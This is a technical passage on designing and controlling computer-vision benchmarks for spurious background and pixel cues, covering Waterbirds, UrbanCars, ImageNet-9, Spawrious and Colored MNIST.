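The three mislabelled species, out of 200, matter because they fall in the smaller class, water birds. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and about 24 remain after the validation images are taken out, so roughly 72 of the 1,113 water birds are mislabelled. About 5% of the mislabelled birds are on land, so about 4 of the 56 "water birds on land" are probably land birds in a forest, with nothing to suggest water.

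The test set has the same problem, at a rate of 6% or 7% in that group, so a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 93% there. Liu and colleagues report 91.4% for group DRO, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. A network can still score above 93%, however, because the training set gives the same three species the same wrong label, and the network can learn to classify towhees as water birds. For the best methods, differences of a few points in worst-group accuracy may partly reflect how well each one learned the wrong labels.

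Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not apply this correction in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. They still label the three species as water birds in a dataset they built from CUB.

CUB's species labels also contain errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained classification, reports an error rate of about 4% and uses a corrected version called CUB++. Most of these errors probably do little harm in Waterbirds, since confusing two kinds of gull doesn't change the label "water bird". There seems to be no comparable published count of errors in the masks. A designer can roughly estimate the number by pasting a sample of birds onto a plain, bright background, where missing beaks and leftover patches of lake are easy to see.

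### Citybirds: the same birds with other backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues released their scripts so that others could change the backgrounds or the group sizes. Citybirds is a variant of Waterbirds that keeps the birds but changes the background pool to include city scenes. To make a dataset of this kind, a designer replaces the scene categories in step 3 and reruns the later steps. Places has suitable categories, such as *alley*, *crosswalk* and *downtown*.

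If the designer keeps the same list of pairs, the masks, labels and four group sizes stay the same. So do the mistakes, including the towhee's label as a water bird. Any difference in accuracy between the two datasets must then come from the backgrounds or the randomness of training.

The difference could arise in at least two ways. City scenes may be easier or harder to recognise than lakes, or may hide more or less of the birds' outlines. The networks may also have learned one of the correlations already, because researchers usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, where gulls presumably appear near water much more often than in alleys. Some of the reliance on water measured with Waterbirds could therefore come from ImageNet, whereas a network has to learn an arbitrary link between birds and streets mostly from the planted data. A later section compares how well the two datasets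 work as benchmarks.

### UrbanCars: two cues at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a benchmark in which a network has to tell urban cars, such as saloons and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. The two spurious cues are the background and another object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

The cars come from Stanford Cars, a dataset covering 196 car models. It provides a box around each car but no mask, so Li and colleagues produced masks with MaskFormer, a segmentation model. When it detected several cars in a photograph, they kept the one whose mask best fitted the box. They then ran MaskFormer again on the cut-out cars and discarded every image in which it detected a person.

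They again took backgrounds from Places, using alleys, crosswalks, downtown streets, petrol stations, garages and driveways as urban scenes, and forest, field and desert roads as country scenes. They removed scenes that contained people, cars or any of the objects used as the second cue, because a cow already in a field, for example, would have made the label for the second cue wrong.

The second objects come from LVIS, a dataset with hand-made masks. The urban ones are fire hydrants, stop signs, street signs, parking meters and traffic lights, and the country ones are cows, horses and sheep. Li and colleagues rejected masks in several pieces, because something usually stood in front of those objects. They pasted the car in the centre, with its longer side scaled to half the image width, and the second object on the right, scaled to a quarter of the width.

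Each cue matches the class in 95% of the training images, and the two cues are independent within a class. The share of images in which both match is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The training set has 4,000 images per class:

| Background | Second object | Share | Images per class | Accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 | 99.2% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
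| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

The accuracies are calculated from the average and the gaps that Li and colleagues report for a ResNet-50. Accuracy is 11 to 15 points below the average of 97.6% when one cue conflicts with the car, and 69 points below it when both do, far more than the two separate drops combined. When only one cue conflicts, the other still supports the right answer, but when both conflict, the network mostly follows them instead of the car, and its accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing.

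UrbanCars also has at least one odd label. Li and colleagues list the Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible, a sports car, as a country car, but the coupé version as an urban car. "Vantage" contains "van", so the cause may be another text search, though that wouldn't explain why the coupé is labelled urban.

### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues used UrbanCars to test mitigation methods that are given information about only one of the two cues. This is the usual situation outside a planted benchmark, because people correct the problem they have noticed. For each model, the table gives accuracy on the groups where one or both cues conflict with the class, minus the model's average accuracy, in percentage points. Subsampling discards training images until all known groups are the same size.

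| Method | Cue labels used | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

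With background labels alone, group DRO reduced the accuracy drop caused by a conflicting background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop caused by a conflicting object rose from 11.2 points to 26.9. With object labels alone, the object drop shrank and the background drop grew.

The group sizes help to explain the most extreme figure in the table, 60.2 points. Subsampling by object keeps 200 images for each pair of class and object, 800 in all. The object no longer predicts the class in these images, so the background, which still matches the class in 95% of them, is the only shortcut left. The network also has a tenth of the data to learn about cars from, which could account for part of that figure. Subsampling by both cues leaves 10 images in each of eight groups, and average accuracy drops to 71.1%.

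Relying more on the second cue doesn't always make the model worse overall. In every row of the table, accuracy drops less than under standard training when both cues conflict. For group DRO with background labels, accuracy on these images is 39.5%, compared with 28.4% under standard training. Accuracy gets worse on images in which only the second cue conflicts, which are 19 times as common in the training data as images in which both do.

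Methods that need no cue labels also reduced the accuracy loss from one cue while increasing the loss from the other. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, tripled the loss from a conflicting background to 45.0 points and reduced the loss from a conflicting object to 4.8. JTT's results depended on how long the first model trained. After one pass through the data, the background loss fell to 8.1 points and the object loss rose to 13.3. After two passes, the background loss was 23.3 points and the object loss was 5.3.

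Li and colleagues trace this to the order in which a network learns the cues. After one training pass, the standard network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the second object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A method that uses an early model's errors to find exceptions therefore finds mostly exceptions to the background cue at first, and more exceptions to the object cue later.

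The trade-off can be avoided. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, slightly reduced all three losses. Li and colleagues' own method trains separate final layers on images with swapped backgrounds, images with swapped objects and unaltered images, then combines their predictions. It reduced the losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires knowing both cues in advance, and on UrbanCars it also uses the masks. These 2023 experiments show a weakness of any benchmark with a single cue. A method can score well by shifting the network's reliance to a cue the benchmark doesn't measure. Li and colleagues also found similar trade-offs on ImageNet, partly by using a watermark test described in a later section.

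### Choosing masks, edges, positions and scenes

Hand-made masks are safer where they exist, but they take time to make. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, an annotator marked the birds in 287 Waterbirds images in a little over four hours, about 50 seconds per image. Those masks only mark coarse patches, which was enough to train a detector for the remaining images but would be far too rough for cutting out a bird. Marking the whole training set this coarsely would still take about 67 hours.

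A segmentation model can outline objects with almost no manual work, so UrbanCars could use images of cars that nobody had outlined. However, the model's mistakes may differ between classes. If it cuts off the beds of pickup trucks more often than the boots of saloons, a damaged outline becomes evidence for "country car". Mask errors that correlate with class add an unplanned cue, while random errors only make the task harder. Checking a sample of masks from each class separately is therefore worthwhile.

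Soft mask edges look more natural but mix in some of the old background, while hard edges give every object a jagged outline that no camera would produce. If the outline is equally jagged in all groups, it can't help a network tell them apart, although it may lower accuracy everywhere. A halo whose colour depends on the old background is worse because it may differ between groups, even if it is much harder to see. For a planted benchmark, I would choose a slightly shrunken hard mask over a soft one that looks better.

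Fixed positions and sizes, as in UrbanCars, keep the objects from covering each other and make both cues equally easy to find in every image. Dembinsky and colleagues instead pasted their garments at random places and angles, so a network can't learn where to find them. With photographs, random placement can put a car in the sky. Fixed placement can also cause problems, because an object near the edge may be cropped. Many training programs scale images to 256 pixels and then keep only the central 224, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* does for Waterbirds. This removes 16 pixels on each side, or a quarter of a 64-pixel fire hydrant at the very edge.

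The hardest choice is whether to use scenes that could not occur. A pickup truck in an alley looks ordinary, but a network may fail on a puffin in a bamboo forest because the whole picture is strange, not because it relies on the background to identify the bird. Using backgrounds that are plausible for both classes makes this less likely. It also rules out many of the correlations that people most want to study, since water predicts water birds precisely because they don't live in places like bamboo forests.

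Wang and colleagues avoided pasting by leaving the birds in their original CUB photographs and having a vision-language model label each background as water or land. They corrected 500 wrong answers from a vision-language model about whether a bird was a land or a water bird, then tested the corrected model on other photographs of the same species. With one of the correction methods, LiveEdit, the model was right about 96.2% of land birds on land but only 67.7% of land birds on water. Halos and jagged outlines can't explain this gap, but the photographs may differ in distance, light and pose as well as in background. Removing the background did not settle whether it caused the gap. Doing so raised LiveEdit's overall accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4%, but lowered that of Wang and colleagues' own method from 93.4% to 89.0%, perhaps because a bird on a blank background is an unusual picture.

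## Controls for pasting errors, and generated scenes as an alternative

A model can fail on a pasted image because the object has a visible seam, casts no shadow or is far too large for the scene, whatever the background shows. Researchers separate the effects of these pasting errors from the effect of the new background by using control images that keep the original correlation.

### The ImageNet-9 variants

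Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the best-known set of such controls. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. ImageNet provides boxes around many objects but no outlines, so they traced the outlines with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings within a box.

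They then made seven altered versions of the dataset. In the names, FG stands for foreground (the object) and BG for background.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle in its place | Unaltered |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with repeated background | Unaltered |
| No-FG | Black silhouette in its place | Unaltered |
| Only-FG | Unaltered | Black |
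| Mixed-Same | Unaltered | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unaltered | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unaltered | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

Xiao and colleagues filled the rectangle in Only-BG-T by repeating the largest strip of background outside the box. A neural network could have filled it more convincingly, but it might have put an insect in the hole in a picture of a flower. The three Mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, so they don't include the donor photograph's own object. Xiao and colleagues also checked the test images by hand and removed those with very poor outlines or with another object of the same class left in the background.

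The versions with the object removed still contain some information about it. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on No-FG scored 70.9%, while one trained and tested on Only-BG-T scored 50.3% (guessing gives 11.1%). No-FG keeps the object's outline, which probably explains much of the 20-point difference. Rectangles can also help, since a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the two versions with rectangles, although it had learned nothing about backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rectangle, which shows how large the missing object was.

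### Why Mixed-Same is the control

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Images in both versions have a GrabCut outline, a seam and a donor background with a filled-in rectangle. They differ in whether the background comes from the right class. Original images differ from Mixed-Rand images in that respect and in everything the processing does. The drop from Original to Mixed-Rand therefore has two parts:

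$$A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{rand}} = (A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{same}}) + (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{rand}})$$

The first bracket is the cost of cutting and pasting, plus the loss of the particular scene in which the object was photographed. The second is the background gap. Xiao and colleagues reported these results in 2020:

| Network | Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap (points) |
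|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-9, enlarged | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-9 | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

The enlarged training set has about four times as many images of the same nine classes. For MobileNet-v3, a small network designed for phones, the gap is 69.7 − 56.1 = 13.6 points. Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would have given a gap of 34.9 points.

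The two ResNet-50 networks with about 96% accuracy on Original have different background gaps, 6.0 points for the one trained on ImageNet and 14.3 for the one trained on the enlarged ImageNet-9. Their losses from Original to Mixed-Rand are similar, at 19.9 and 20.7 points, and alone would suggest that the networks rely on the background about equally. Most of the ImageNet network's loss, however, already occurs on Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the right class.

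Xiao and colleagues report as a main result that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This figure is probably too high because it doesn't control for pasting errors. It is the share of images that a network got right in Original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. For the network trained on ImageNet-9, accuracy is 32.4 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Original, but it is already 12.2 points lower on Mixed-Same.

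### What the 2020 gaps depended on

Across the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the enlarged ImageNet-9. They tested whether the number of classes explained this difference, since telling 116 kinds of dog apart might make a network rely on the dog itself. Splitting the nine classes into 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding training images hardly changed the gap, so the difference between the two training sets remained unexplained.

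The ImageNet networks also scored much lower on backgrounds alone. On Only-BG-T, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 17.8%, and the one trained on the enlarged ImageNet-9 scored 43.6%. This comparison may be unfair because only 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to the nine groups, so an ImageNet network shown only a background can also be wrong by choosing one of the other 630 classes.

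Training on Mixed-Rand nearly eliminated the gap because the background no longer predicted the class. It also lowered accuracy on Original images by 12.7 points compared with training on ordinary ImageNet-9. Some of that loss comes from the model no longer using helpful backgrounds, and some may come from the training images having seams that the test images lack.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. One background from an insect photograph made a network predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. These figures measure worst-case failures, not how often a network would fail on ordinary scenes. Such a search also tends to pick out any backgrounds that still contain part of an insect or have an unusually misleading fill pattern.

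In 2020, more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were better at guessing the class from the background alone. A 2026 study described below found that newer networks still lose accuracy on mismatched backgrounds.

### What the control still misses

Mixed-Same also contains many mismatches. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a penguin can be pasted onto the background of a hummingbird photograph and still count as matching. The background gap doesn't include errors caused by such mismatches, so it tends to underestimate reliance on the background.

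Some Mixed-Rand images also get a background from their own class. If the program draws the donor class evenly from all nine, this happens to one image in nine. Removing those images would multiply the gap from Mixed-Same by 9/8, raising it from 14.3 points to about 16. Mixed-Next has no such images, and the same ResNet-50 scored 71.2% on it, 18.7 points below Mixed-Same.

Seams made by the same program can also differ in visibility. A fish with a thin rim of blue water around it blends into another underwater scene but stands out against a road. The seam is then more obvious in Mixed-Rand than in Mixed-Same, so the control doesn't fully remove its effect. Measuring the jump in colour along each object's edge would show the size of this difference.

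### Position and size

Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre and of a typical size. Networks are sensitive to an object's position, so pasting it into a corner can affect their predictions whatever the background shows. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *ForAug* by cutting out objects, filling the holes they left, and recombining objects and backgrounds at chosen positions and sizes.

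They shrank each object, placed it in each cell of a 3 × 3 grid in turn and calculated

$$\text{centre bias} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean accuracy in the eight outer cells}}{\text{accuracy in the centre cell}}$$

For ten networks trained on ImageNet, the centre bias ranged from 17.7% to 24.0%, with ResNet-50 the highest. At 24%, a network that recognised 80% of objects in the centre would recognise about 61% elsewhere. That 19-point drop is larger than most of the background gaps that Xiao and colleagues found. Accuracy was generally lowest in the corners.

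*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that centre bias is also widespread among variants of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Test and control images therefore need the object in the same place. Random placement is safe only if the object's position does not depend on the background.

Nauen and colleagues tested the effect of size by multiplying each object's normal size by a factor and measuring accuracy relative to that at the normal size. Networks trained on their recombined images did better than ordinary ones, especially when the objects were small. The same training lowered ResNet-50's centre bias from 24.0% to 16.4%, but raised one small transformer's from 18.9% to 19.5%.

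Nauen and colleagues also added the steps of their method one at a time and measured how each affected accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Pasting objects onto backgrounds from which the original object had been removed, instead of onto whole photographs, raised accuracy by 25.7 points. Smoothing the edges of the pasted objects raised it by 0.1 points. This suggests that, at least in training images, a second object is a much more serious error than a rough edge, although they added the smoothing late, when the training set already included unaltered photographs and there was little left to improve.

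In experiments, accuracy fell quickly as the masks shrank, while enlarging them did little harm. Designers who shrink masks to remove halos should shrink them only slightly, especially around small objects. Enlarging the masks isn't a safe alternative for a benchmark, because it brings the halo back.

### Matched pairs

An average gap of 6 points could mean that a network stopped recognising 6% of the objects, or that it stopped recognising 10% and began to recognise another 4%. Comparing two versions of each image shows which happened.

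Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired each image with a counterpart that has the same object at the same position and scale. In Waterbirds, they swapped land backgrounds for water backgrounds and vice versa. In UrbanCars, they could also delete the second object, because the background beneath it was still available from the compositing process. For ImageNet-9, they paired a Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image only if both had the same object in the same place.

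They checked the pairs before testing any network on them:

- **Unedited pixels.** For pairs made with a dataset's own compositing process, the average change outside the edited region could be at most one brightness step out of 255.
- **The object.** When they replaced a background, a separate image model, DINOv2, had to represent the object almost identically in both images (a similarity of at least 0.93, where 1 is identical).
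- **Visible faults.** They inspected 100 random pairs for each dataset and editing method. If more than 5% had faults such as halos, leftover cues or damaged objects, they revised the method and inspected again.

Even a perfect pair needs a control, because any new background might affect the network's output. Wang and Lu used a "sham edit", which replaces the background with another of the same type, such as one lake with another. Mixed-Same provides the same kind of control for a whole dataset. In an invented example, a network's score for "water bird" is 4.0 for a gull on a lake, 3.4 on a different lake and 1.0 in a forest. The forest lowers the score by 3.0, but the other lake also lowers it by 0.6, so 2.4 of the drop is attributed to the change from water to land.

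Exact pairs also let researchers compare a network's internal features location by location. Wang and Lu ran both images in a pair through a network, then replaced one image's features at the background's location with those from the other. This undid most of the background's effect on the answer in early layers but not in later ones, apparently because information from the background had by then spread to other parts of the network. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the change typically came 57% to 66% of the way through the network, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

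They found such a point in 86% to 93% of the pairs. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the network's score for its original answer by at least 0.5, so these percentages don't measure how often networks rely on the background.

### Black, white and noise backgrounds

Another way to test for reliance on the background is to replace it with one that carries no information about the class. Black is the usual choice, but few photographs have a black background, so a network may fail because the image is unusual.

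Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed ImageNet objects on three neutral backgrounds: black, white and 1/f noise. The noise combines random wave patterns whose strength is inversely proportional to their frequency, so a pattern with twice as many waves across the image is half as strong. This gives the noise roughly the same balance of coarse and fine patterns as a natural photograph, without a recognisable scene.

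Accuracy on the isolated objects was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. It varied little between the three backgrounds, so the black background is unlikely to have caused most of the drop. But all three leave the same hard edge around the object, and none is a natural background that matches it, so the drop of 12 to 16 points still includes the effect of cutting the object out.

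Bersch and colleagues also tested the opposite case, with the object removed and the hole filled. Six representative models, choosing among 1,000 classes, correctly predicted the missing object for 13.3% of these backgrounds on average. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

### Measuring how wrong a background is

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand allow only two cases, a matching class or a random one. For their main experiment, Bersch and colleagues instead ranked the classes from most to least similar to the class of the object originally in the scene. For a background from a photograph of a hen, other birds would rank near the top and unrelated objects near the bottom.

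The ranking is based on the final layers of ten image classifiers, which hold a list of weights for each class. Classes with similar lists are treated as similar. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on the resulting 953,862 images.

Accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less alike. It was 14.5 points lower on average for the farthest 25 classes than for the nearest 25, with drops of about 9 to 19 points depending on the model. Bersch and colleagues didn't count the difference in accuracy between the original photographs and the pasted images as part of this decline, because pasting itself could have caused some of it.

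They then checked whether pasting errors could explain the trend:

- **Position, size and outline.** None of 18 measured properties changed much with distance. The largest estimated contribution to the decline was about 0.4 points, from the size of the box around the object.
- **Difficult objects and backgrounds.** After allowing for position, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the decline was 9.9 points instead of 14.5. Some of the original trend therefore came from which cut-outs appeared at which distances.
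- **Seams.** In a separate sample of 30,000 images, they measured the jump in brightness and colour along the edges of the objects. Allowing for it changed the estimated decline from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 ranks, which is practically nothing.

The program also stretched many objects because it limited their width and height separately, changing their proportions by about 15% on average. This probably lowered accuracy, but the distortion was almost the same for the nearest and farthest classes, so it can't explain why accuracy fell between them.

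These checks don't cover everything. A boat on a mountain meadow is in the wrong kind of scene, and its lighting and perspective may also be wrong. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate such visual incompatibility from a mismatch in meaning.

The result also depends on how they measured distance. Accuracy still fell steadily with distance when they used several image networks trained independently of the ten classifiers, but distances from a hierarchy of word meanings or from CLIP's text representations gave different curves. The decline therefore follows visual similarity between classes, as image classifiers represent it, but not necessarily similarity in meaning. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human settings, accuracy rose with distance instead.

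The 35 models are mostly image classifiers, and the newest date from about 2023. The study therefore extends the evidence to networks newer than those of 2020, but not to the large multimodal models of 2026.

### Backgrounds that give the class away

A donor background may already contain an object of the class that the designer wants to paste. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) describes an automatic filter that discards a background if an ImageNet classifier ranks the object's class among its top five predictions.

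The filter can also discard backgrounds that are empty but typical. Bersch and colleagues found that some models ranked the removed object's class among their top five predictions for about 40% of backgrounds. A classifier that has learned to associate reefs with fish may predict "fish" for an empty reef. Removing such scenes is reasonable if the goal is a neutral background, but in a control like Mixed-Same it would make the matching backgrounds less informative and the measured gap too small.

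Nauen and colleagues' method can have a similar effect. It makes up to three masks for each image and scores them with six classifiers. A mask scores higher if the classifiers can recognise the object on grey but can't recognise its class from the filled background. That suits their main purpose, making training images. For a control set, it is safer to look for leftover objects by eye or with an object detector than to test whether a classifier can predict the class from the scene.

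### Generating the whole scene

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. It can generate a dog and a beach together, so the dog has no cut edge and its lighting usually matches the scene. *Spawrious*, the 2023 benchmark of dog pictures, uses this method.

It has four breeds (bulldogs, corgis, dachshunds and labradors) and six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). The researchers filtered out unsuitable generated pictures using a captioning model, which describes an image in words. The dataset has about 152,000 images, or roughly 6,300 for each of the 24 combinations. With a generator, the designer can make as many images of corgis in the jungle as needed, whereas Waterbirds is limited to the birds in CUB.

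*Spawrious* comes in one-to-one and many-to-many designs, each with easy, medium and hard versions that differ in which breeds go with which backgrounds. In 2023, none of the mitigation methods tested with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 70% accuracy on the hardest version, where guessing would give 25%.

That result needs a control as much as one on pasted images does. Low accuracy could mean that the network relied on the background, or that the generator drew some dogs whose breed is hard to tell. To find out which, a researcher can train the same network on an equal mix of breeds and backgrounds and test it on the same images. If it scores 95%, the dogs are recognisable and the correlation caused most of the errors, but if it scores 75%, much of the difficulty comes from the images themselves.

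### What generated scenes give up

Pasting can place the same corgi, pixel for pixel, on a beach and in snow, whereas a generator produces a new dog for each image. The dog in the snow may have a thicker coat, stand further away or show only its head above a drift. If these differences depend on the background, changing the background also changes the core feature.

Wang and Lu ran into this problem when they wanted matched pairs from *Spawrious*, whose images have no separate layers. They had to go back to pasting to regain control over the object. They cut out the dogs using two segmentation models and kept a mask only if the two largely agreed. They then removed the dog from a second picture, filled the hole with a generator and pasted the first dog onto the result, softening its edges to hide the seams.

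A generator also adds unplanned correlations. It learned from photographs in which some breeds appear more often in some places, so it may draw a typical labrador beside water but a less typical one in a desert. A captioning model can check that the image contains a dog and sand, but it may not detect that the dog looks less like a labrador. Some of the desert labradors would then have unreliable labels, and a classifier's errors on them could be mistaken for reliance on the background.

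Experience with using generators to fill holes suggests that this is a practical concern. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic filling often left duplicated textures, impossible structures or parts of the old object, so they supervised the filling themselves. Wang and Lu asked their generator for an empty background without dogs or other animals, but still made three attempts for each picture and used a detector to reject any attempt in which an animal remained or a new one appeared.

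A designer can test for unplanned correlations by cutting the dogs out of a sample of images and, for each breed separately, training a classifier to guess the background from the dog alone. With six equally common backgrounds, the classifier should score about 17% if there are no such correlations. A much higher score means that the dogs differ between backgrounds, provided the masks are tight enough to leave no sand or snow around the paws.

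An intermediate design keeps more control over the object by generating only the background. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* includes a version that pastes objects from real photographs onto backgrounds made by a text-to-image model, with 100 backgrounds for each category. This provides an almost unlimited supply of scenes and leaves the object unchanged, but there is still a seam where the object meets the background.

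Kattakinda, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts*, pasted objects onto backgrounds, then used each result and a text description to guide a generator that redrew the whole picture. Their dataset, D3S, has about 120,000 images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes and ten kinds of background. People checked the labels of more than 17,000 of the images.

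Such a generator adds noise to the guide picture and then removes it step by step, following the text. A little noise keeps the object nearly the same but may leave the seam visible. Adding more removes the seam but changes the object more, so it's worth checking at each noise level whether people still recognise the object.

Pasted pairs with a same-class control seem better for measuring how much a finished model relies on backgrounds. Seams had almost no effect on the trend that Bersch and colleagues measured, whereas generating a scene can change the object, which the researcher wants to hold constant. Generated scenes have a clearer advantage when an experiment needs a large training set, natural-looking contact between object and ground, or combinations with too few photographs.

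### Generated images as a check on suspected cues

Generated images can also test whether a suspected cue causes a model's errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested 194 suspected cues in vision-language models by generating images with and without each cue. If a model does much worse on the images with the cue, the cue probably caused the original error.

They generated 20 images per candidate, at about 8 cents each. This check removed about a third of the suspected cues, leaving 124 types of correlation in the final set.

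Twenty images can only reveal a large effect. If ten contain the cue and ten lack it, and accuracy is near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The images with and without the cue also show different objects in different scenes, which adds variation that matched pairs would remove. Sets this small are good enough for screening hundreds of suspected cues with little effort, but measuring how strongly a model relies on one cue would take many more images.

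The final benchmark has 1,364 multiple-choice questions, with one real picture and ten generated ones for each type of correlation. The best of 15 models tested in 2025 answered 37.1% correctly. The score is this low partly because the researchers chose the questions from a model's mistakes. It shows that different models shared many of these weaknesses, but it isn't an estimate of how often they would fail on ordinary pictures.

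## Adding colours, patches, borders, noise and watermarks

Compositing is worth the effort when a benchmark tests whether models rely on the scene. If any irrelevant cue would work, a designer can add one directly to the original image's pixels. This takes a few lines of code and leaves no seam around the object.

### Writing the cue into the pixels

1. Choose one cue value for each class, such as ten colours for ten classes.
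2. For each image, draw the matching value with probability p. Otherwise draw one of the remaining values, all equally likely.
3. Write the cue into the pixels.
4. Save a clean copy of the image without the cue, and record the class and the cue value. A copy of the cue on plain grey is also useful, because it shows what a network can do with the cue alone.

The clean copy and the altered image form a matched pair that differs only in the cue. One formula covers most cues:

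$$x' = (1 - a\,m)\,x + a\,m\,c$$

Here x is the original brightness of a pixel, c is the brightness of the cue, m is 1 where the cue goes and 0 elsewhere, and a is the opacity, between 0 and 1. For a tint, m is 1 everywhere and a is low. For a patch or a border, m is 1 in a small region and a is 1, so the cue replaces the pixels. For a watermark, m is 1 on the letters and a has an intermediate value. For noise, the program adds a random number to each pixel instead.

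A white watermark (c = 255) with an opacity of 0.3 raises grey fur from 100 to 146.5 but leaves a white wall at 255. If the objects in one class are mostly pale, the watermark is harder to see in that class than in the others, so the cue is less available there.

Tints and noise cover the whole image, so cropping can't remove them, but they also alter the object. Patches, borders and watermarks are local. They change the object only where they overlap it, but cropping can remove them.

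Some designs add a patch to the images of one class and leave the other class without one. The absence of a patch is then a cue for the second class, so clean copies are not neutral. A network that relied on the patch would assign them all to the second class. Using two patches of different colours, one for each class, avoids this.

### Colored MNIST and its label noise

MNIST is a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into Colored MNIST in 2019, with two classes and two colours:

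1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose a colour according to the label after flipping. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set.
4. Draw the digit in red or green accordingly.

Step 2 adds label noise, which limits how well any rule based on shape can do:

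| Rule | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

If the two Colored MNIST training sets are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images. When shape and colour indicate different classes, colour is right about 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75), so the most accurate rule for the pooled data always follows colour. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a network that recognised every bird would beat one that relied on the background.

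Colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of images in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape does so for 75% in both. The change in colour's reliability is evidence against relying on it, but a method that pools the two sets loses this evidence.

The label noise also gives the scores fixed reference points. A model that uses only shape gets 75% on the test set, apart from chance variation. It can do clearly better only by using colour in the opposite way from training, which would give 90%, so a test score of 80% is a reason to suspect that someone tuned the method on the test set. Training accuracy well above 85% shows that the network has memorised individual images.

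The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the program chooses the colour from the true digit and flips the labels afterwards, the noise weakens both cues. At a nominal 90%, colour then agrees with the final label in only 70% of images (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and at a nominal 80%, in 65%. Shape, at 75%, is the better predictor, so the dataset no longer tests what it was meant to test. Counting how often the colour and the final label agree in the finished files reveals the mistake.

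### Patches in the corners

Decoy-MNIST, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps all ten digits as classes and adds a small grey patch in a randomly chosen corner. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports that the shade of the patch determines the digit exactly in training (p = 1) and has no connection with it in testing. A small network with standard training reached an average accuracy of 63.9% across groups and 22.4% in the worst group.

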